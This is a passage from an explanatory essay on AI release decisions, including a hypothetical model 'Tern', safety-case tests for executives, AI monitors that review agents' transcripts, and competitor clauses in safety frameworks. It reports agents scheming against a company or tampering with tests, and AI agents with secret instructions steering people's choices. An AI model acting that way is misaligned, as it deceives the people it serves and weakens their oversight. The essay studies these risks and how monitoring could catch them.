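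- **Arguments.** An outsider can't follow a debate about secret evidence. METR adds that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.
- **Track records.** These are short, and success with last year's model may say little about this year's.

Track records are particularly unhelpful for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance that Tern causes a catastrophe at 0.5% and another puts it at 5%. If no catastrophe happens, the first had given that outcome a 99.5% chance and the second 95%, so the result only slightly favours the first expert's estimate.

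Trust is much easier to earn on narrower questions. A tester who predicts how often hired attackers will get past Tern's filter will soon find out whether the prediction was right. A company that recorded such predictions before each test would know within a year whose estimates to trust, at least about filters.

### Making understanding testable

The written statement that Barrett and colleagues propose is meant to show whether a decision maker understands enough to approve a system. In it, the decision maker claims to understand four things well enough for the decision:

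1. The safety justification, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough.
2. The system in its context, including the tools, controls and people around the model.
3. The decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong.
4. The framing, which is why the company is making this decision rather than a different one.

A framing that leaves out options can undermine a decision even when the decision maker understands the question. Tern's chief executive might fully understand the choice of whether to release the model to everyone in June, but never have considered giving it to five vetted laboratories first.

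The decision maker has to show five abilities for each of the four. The questions below are some of the proposed tests, adapted to Tern's chief executive.

| Ability | Question | What a good answer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Which test results could you ignore without changing your decision? | Separate the results that matter, such as the filter's failure rate, from those that do not |
| Explain | What would you tell a hospital manager you are sure of, and what do you not understand? | Leave the manager able to repeat the main points correctly |
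| Predict | What if three dangerous requests in a hundred get past the filter, instead of one? | Recognise that an attacker who tries a hundred times now has about a 95% chance of success, up from 63% |
| Challenge | It is December, and the release has proved unsafe. What did you probably misjudge? | Name a specific weakness, such as the two weeks of testing |
| Revise | The engineers you relied on turn out not to have understood a risk you accepted. What now? | Say what evidence to get, and whether to narrow or stop the release meanwhile |

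Other tests are harder to rehearse for. An expert might plant errors in the safety case and see whether the chief executive finds them, or ask the executive to defend the case without help from AI.

A chief executive does not have to reconstruct every statistical test. The method allows what Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference, in which the decision maker understands what a piece of evidence contributes and can justify trusting the people who produced it. Saying "I trust our biologists" would not be enough, but it would probably be enough to say that an outside biologist regraded the plans without knowing which group they came from and got the same result.

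The decision maker also keeps a register of what they do not fully understand, recording how well they understand each item and whether the decision depends on it. Tern's chief executive may know nothing about the model's internal architecture and need only the test results. It is more serious if they do not know how the graders treated the two borderline plans, because the graders' choice halves or doubles the gap between the groups. The chief executive would then have to find out, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

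The statement also includes any lingering unease, which becomes a reason to look for an awkward fact or an unexamined assumption. OpenAI's testers felt this kind of unease about GPT-4o.

### What the two trials found

Four people with different backgrounds, including safety engineering and philosophy, spent 12 weeks trying out the method, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. They invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product software. The team examined the risk that the agent would make mistakes or scheme (secretly work against the company).

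The team started with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme successfully. The argument did not transfer well to RobotCorp because it relied on oversight inside Google that a customer would not have. It also covered only severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team ended up asking whether to pay for better controls and more evidence instead of whether to deploy the agent.

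Writing the statements also exposed gaps in understanding. The register for the decision recorded that its author had no grasp of where the safety target of one in 10,000 came from or what would be lost by delaying. The decision depended on both, so an executive with the same gaps could not work out a cut-off like the one for Tern, however good the test results were.

The second trial applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with current techniques would lead to human extinction. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty against building it. The team only sketched this case. They found that the method still helped to organise the argument, although much of the evidence was theories and analogies, since nobody can measure a system that does not exist. They suspected that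 nobody could rebut all the serious objections to the argument.

These trials show that people can write such statements and design questions about them, but nobody took the tests, so it is still unknown whether the questions work. The team was also judging its own method, and each member covered only one of the four things a decision maker has to understand. A well-coached executive might pass and still make poor decisions. However, team members discovered gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped write, which suggests the exercise is useful even if nobody marks the answers.

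Long chains of deference remain a problem. A chief executive may rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of those three judgements independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is only about 73%. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could justify trusting the whole chain.

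### When AI agents do the reviewing

The last link in the chain is increasingly an AI agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, divides what developers hand over to agents into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised.

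Review is moving in the same direction. Pistillo and colleagues infer from a post OpenAI published in March 2026 that the company sent between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' coding sessions to people for review. The post predates the attack on Hugging Face, so the share may have changed since.

Their estimate for Anthropic is lower still, with people reading about one in every one to two million transcripts of agents' work. The company published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's summary, a monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, other automated systems review those, and about 50 reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues add that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

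The transcript total may be too high. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that another monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions in August. If both figures cover the same activity, each transcript contains only about two to five decisions, which seems low for agents that carry out long tasks. But even if the true total were a tenth as large, people would read no more than about one transcript in 100,000.

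These figures cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. Engineers also see agents' work when they use or build on it. They may notice that a program gives the wrong answer, but they are less likely to look for signs that an agent has tampered with a test.

People still make the go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues found that decisions such as whether to release a model remained with chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and officers such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But it is unclear which decisions the companies will always reserve for people. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

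The report recommends that developers publish a list of these reserved decisions and disclose any case in which an agent made one anyway. It also recommends that outsiders check the companies' disclosures, which could bring Apollo more work.

### Can anyone answer for an AI-written summary?

Suppose an AI model condenses Tern's test results into the two pages the chief executive reads. The board can still question and dismiss the chief executive over the release, so formal accountability is unchanged. Executives have always approved things based on summaries other people wrote.

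When the head of safety writes a summary for the board, the board can ask her why she wrote "no statistically significant uplift" rather than "nearly twice as often", and she could lose her job if she misled anyone. An AI model can also generate an explanation, but the board cannot be sure that it matches how the model produced the summary, and has no useful way to punish the model. Whoever chose the model and checked its work therefore has to answer for the summary.

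An executive's approval may also reflect less of their own judgment than it appears to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each participant had an AI agent with secret instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. An executive who always approves what a summary recommends is in effect letting the summary's author decide.

There is still a strong case for automated review. If each transcript took five minutes to read, reviewing 50 million a week would take more than 100,000 people working full-time. Without AI monitors, nobody would review most of this activity. Monitors can also stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's checks every action before the agent carries it out and blocks about one in 47,000. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it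 three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

AI reviewers can also build up a long track record, which human experts on frontier models mostly lack. A developer can plant a thousand faults in agents' work and count how many the monitor misses. Apollo has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent for the people who review what the monitors flag, although American airport security tests its staff this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens.

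Testing reviewers with planted faults reveals more than reading extra transcripts would. The 50 transcripts that reach a person at Anthropic each week have already been through the monitors, so reading them cannot reveal what the monitors missed. Choosing 50 at random would hardly help, because if one transcript in 100,000 contained a serious problem, the weekly sample would have about a 0.05% chance of including one. If reviewers caught all of 300 planted faults, the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of faults like those. It would know much less about faults that nobody had thought to plant.

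Goldman's warning about followers also applies here. If ten copies of one model all approve a summary, the other nine approvals add little to the first, because the copies probably share the same blind spots. If the reviewer is a version of Tern, it may also share whatever fault the tests were meant to find. A model from another developer would be a better check, though not a fully independent one if both companies trained their models in similar ways.

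Tern's chief executive could answer for a decision based on an AI-written summary if someone had measured how often the summarising model leaves out a planted problem, and a person had traced the most important claims back to the original results. Without both checks, the chief executive could not justify deferring to the summary, and an honest register would list it among the things the decision depended on that they did not understand.

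## Does urgency justify less scrutiny?

Checking a summary against the original results, getting an outside review and answering an objection in writing all take time. Decision makers who skip these checks often say they had no time. Sometimes this is true. For example, a company that finds its AI agents inside another firm's servers should stop them before it writes a report. But people also say it about deadlines they chose themselves and could move.

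### Where does the deadline come from?

| Source of urgency | Is the deadline real? | Who created it? | Who bears the cost of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency already under way | Usually, because the harm grows while people wait | An attacker, an accident or the organisation's own neglect | The public, both from a wrong action and from a late one |
| Competition between companies | Partly, since a late company may lose customers | The companies together | Mostly people outside the company |
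| Rivalry between states | Hard to tell, because the evidence is often secret | Governments reacting to one another | People in every country |
| A date the organisation set itself | Only if moving it would be costly | The organisation's leaders | Users, the public and the staff who get the blame |

In the earlier formula for releasing Tern, an emergency raises *D*, the harm from delay, for everyone, but competition raises it mainly for the company. If, as before, a dangerous Tern would do society 100 times as much harm as a month's delay, and the probability *p* that Tern is dangerous is 2%, the executives should wait.

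Now a rival announces a similar model for July. If Tern comes out second, its company might lose ten times as much as society loses from the delay, because customers would buy the rival's model. An executive who uses the company's loss as *D* gets a cut-off of about 9% and releases Tern. But customers who switched would still have a useful tool, so society would lose little more than before.

A government's claim that it is in a race is harder to test. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than earlier forecasts. The United States was ahead. China's AI developers may be closer behind than the Soviets were, but the episode is a good reason to let someone outside the responsible agency, such as a committee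 of legislators, examine the secret evidence for such claims.

A self-imposed deadline can feel as binding as an emergency. The Challenger engineers found this when a NASA manager asked whether he should wait until April to launch. Such deadlines often come with competitive pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

### Has speed reduced checking?

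Two months after GPT-4o launched, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though a member of its Preparedness team conceded that this was not the best way to do it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

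OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, says the company changed its testing because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had built automated tests that could keep up, and experts would still do slower studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

This reply is fair but incomplete. A computer can run tests in an hour that once took a tester a week, so the number of days does not measure how carefully a company tested. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester described abilities that people found by spending a long time with the model, and a one-week schedule would have missed them.

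There is less evidence about 2026, because developers do not routinely publish how long they tested a model, but the dates for OpenAI's Astra give some idea. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

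The release therefore came 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI ran more tests and strengthened its safeguards in that time, so the dates don't show how long either took. But outsiders had only two days to respond to the final classification.

Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it cannot tell from those tests whether the risk is high or low. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, and faster computers will not solve this problem. Anthropic's account is better evidence than the anonymous reports about OpenAI, because the company was admitting a weakness in its own methods. When the level of risk is unclear, Anthropic says it adds the stronger safeguards without waiting for an answer.

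### Can one company slow down?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic began with an essay saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

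Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to work as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on safety. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work.

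NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) notes that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help slow the automation of AI development. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued instead that companies should get the engineering right and let independent evaluators question them, as auditors do.

Rosenbacke and colleagues explain why the leaders feel unable to act alone. A company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world might be no safer. Investors add to the pressure. By one estimate, Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power total up to $517 billion over 11 months. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also face antitrust regulators, who normally stop competitors from coordinating output.

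Competition is a much stronger argument against a two-year pause than against a two-week one. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer and still released Astra in September. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack and Astra's early results had "added urgency" to the company's work on monitoring and containment. In that case, urgency was a reason to check more. An executive who says that competition rules out another month of testing should have to show what harm a month's delay would do, because company leaders' general complaint about the race doesn't show that.

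### How rivals entered the safety rules

Two developers' safety frameworks account for competition. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. For example, if criminals can already get a free model that writes the malware Tern's filter blocks, the filter will stop fewer attacks.

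To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions rule out a secret change, or one based on a rumour about what a rival might do. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the least careful developer sets the minimum standard. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one reckless release creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and ten other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding an independent 0.5% chance. Each could call its contribution minor, but together they would raise the total risk to about 9.6%.

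The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties has no such clause. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. A rival's recklessness could therefore change OpenAI's requirements under the other framework without clearly changing its promise under this one, although what counts as "acceptable" is open to argument.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has let the company loosen its restrictions because of what others are doing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how this exception broadened. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later, it applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

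Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but reserved the right to lower them. It now promises less, but will do more if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The most demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry, while Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

Anthropic's main reason, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found its old thresholds too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and thought it could not achieve some of the required security alone.

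Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, but acknowledged that it had been easy to think they were more binding.

Williams and Freund were among those who disliked the change at first. A company that stopped work because it could not make a model safe would have alarmed governments. They doubt that a report that rates the risk as too high but justifies proceeding would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks. They argue that if the real problem is that nobody can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

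They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company will break. The old rules also had a serious fault. They gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have meant very expensive safeguards or a halt. The rewrite removed that disincentive, but in doing so it also removed much of what made the threshold matter.

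Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all its researchers and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy covers two situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.

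Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when executives will feel the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report, so the Trust can block the decision. Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to seek regulation. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. If the officer decided that the comparison with rivals had not played "a major role", these approvals would not be needed.

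### How the law handles emergencies

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they adopt it. They can skip these steps for "good cause", meaning that the steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency has to include that finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule, and a court can reject them.

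Courts let regulators skip public comment in some emergencies but not others. In 2004 a federal appeals court allowed it for a rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security threat, given the danger of more attacks like those of September 2001. In 2012 the same court threw out an emergency rule from the Environmental Protection Agency that let the manufacturer Navistar pay a penalty and keep selling truck engines that did not meet a pollution limit. Navistar had chosen a technology that fell short of the limit, and the judges found no emergency beyond the threat to its "bottom line". Another appeals court held in 2018 that an agency's own delay cannot give it good cause to skip public comment.

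By this reasoning, competition would rarely count as an emergency, because a developer that might lose customers to a rival is more like Navistar than an aviation regulator after a terrorist attack.

Some laws also set time limits on emergency rules. The US workplace safety regulator can issue an emergency standard at once if workers face grave danger, but is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. In Britain, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

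These limits can become a formality. American presidents renewed the 1979 national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Later review can fail too. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules over eight years without first publishing a proposal. They often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond. When they did respond, they often improved the rule, which suggests that the missing comments would have been useful.

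### When can someone act first and explain later?

The legal rules suggest four questions for an engineer, executive or minister who wants to act before the usual checks are complete:

1. Would waiting cause serious harm to the public that acting now would prevent?
2. Is the deadline one that the decision maker cannot move?
3. Can someone reverse the decision before it does most of its harm?
4. Has the decision maker written down the reasons, and will someone else with the power to reverse the decision review it by a fixed date?

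If the answer to all four questions is yes, that would justify acting before the decision is scrutinized. People whose own neglect caused an emergency should still act, as OpenAI did when it shut down its hacking tests in July, but they then have to explain both the action and the neglect.

Here is how two decisions from 2026 compare.

| Question | OpenAI's release of Astra | The June restrictions on Anthropic's models |
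|---|---|---|
| Would waiting harm the public? | Perhaps slightly, if defenders needed it to find flaws | Possibly, but officials published no estimate |
| Was the deadline out of their hands? | No, OpenAI chose the date | Yes, if the danger was as serious as they believed |
| Was it reversible in time? | Partly, since OpenAI could withdraw the model but not undo an attack | Yes, and the department lifted the controls within 18 days |
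| Were there written reasons and a dated review? | Reasons on the day, but no announced date for an outside review | Private reasons, and no independent review by a fixed date |

Urgency would be a poor defence of Astra's release date, because trusted defenders could have used the model first while outsiders examined the case for a wider release. The decision therefore has to be justified by the ordinary evidence about the model's risks and safeguards. This does not show that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra or that it skipped any of its own checks.

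The Commerce Department had a better claim to act first. If officials honestly believed that a bypass could soon unlock dangerous abilities, they could not wait months for public comments. But once the models were offline, they had no good reason to keep the entire explanation private. They could have limited the order to 14 days, published a summary of their reasons and asked for an independent assessment by day ten. Extending the order would then have required a new decision based on better evidence.

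### Two clocks

An emergency rule cannot help much if a company is always in a hurry. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of model. The first, the time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, the time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review should establish what the model can do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

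The developer would also publish a completion rule, which lists what staff must finish before the next important step. It might require certain tests, a review of recent incidents, and a named person's acceptance of any remaining uncertainty. The rule is meant to prevent "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases a new model before it has dealt with important questions about the last one.

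Suppose the company behind Tern releases ten models six weeks apart, starting at week 0. One team reviews them in order and needs ten weeks for each.

| Model | Released | Review finished | Weeks in use before the review is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 0 | Week 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Week 12 | Week 30 | 18 |
| 6 | Week 30 | Week 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Week 54 | Week 100 | 46 |

By week 60 the team has reviewed six of the ten models. Each model waits four weeks longer for review than the one before, even though nobody has worked slowly or skipped anything. If the third model has a fault that later models share, the team may not find it until week 30, when the sixth model comes out.

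A second team would clear the queue, because two teams can finish a review every five weeks on average. But each review would still end ten weeks after the release, when the next model would already be in use. If a completion rule had made each release wait for the previous model's review, the company would have released six models by week 54 instead of ten. Under that rule, hiring more reviewers would speed up releases only if it shortened each review.

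The company could save time by giving minor updates a shorter review, or by skipping models it is about to replace. OpenAI's May 2026 framework takes a similar approach to its safety reports for the EU. Every six months OpenAI considers whether to update the report on its most capable models, but it sees no need for an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That is sensible for an occasional replacement. A company that always had another model due within a month could skip every update, although each new model would get its own report.

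Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the clocks once the numbers matter. A developer could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finished on time. They want an outside supervisor to keep both clocks, hold the raw logs and publish any change to the counting rules. Until one exists, the developer would have to keep the clocks itself and publish its definitions.

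Even honestly reported times would not measure safety, since the length of a review does not show how good it was. In principle, checking a model also need not take less time than building it. The paper treats a growing gap as a warning and leaves the decision to pause to the completion rule. Someone still has to write that rule and judge whether the company has met it.

A binding rule would also disadvantage the first company to accept it, so it would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. Any developer could publish the two numbers before then, and from them the company behind Tern would have seen by week 20 that its reviews were falling behind.
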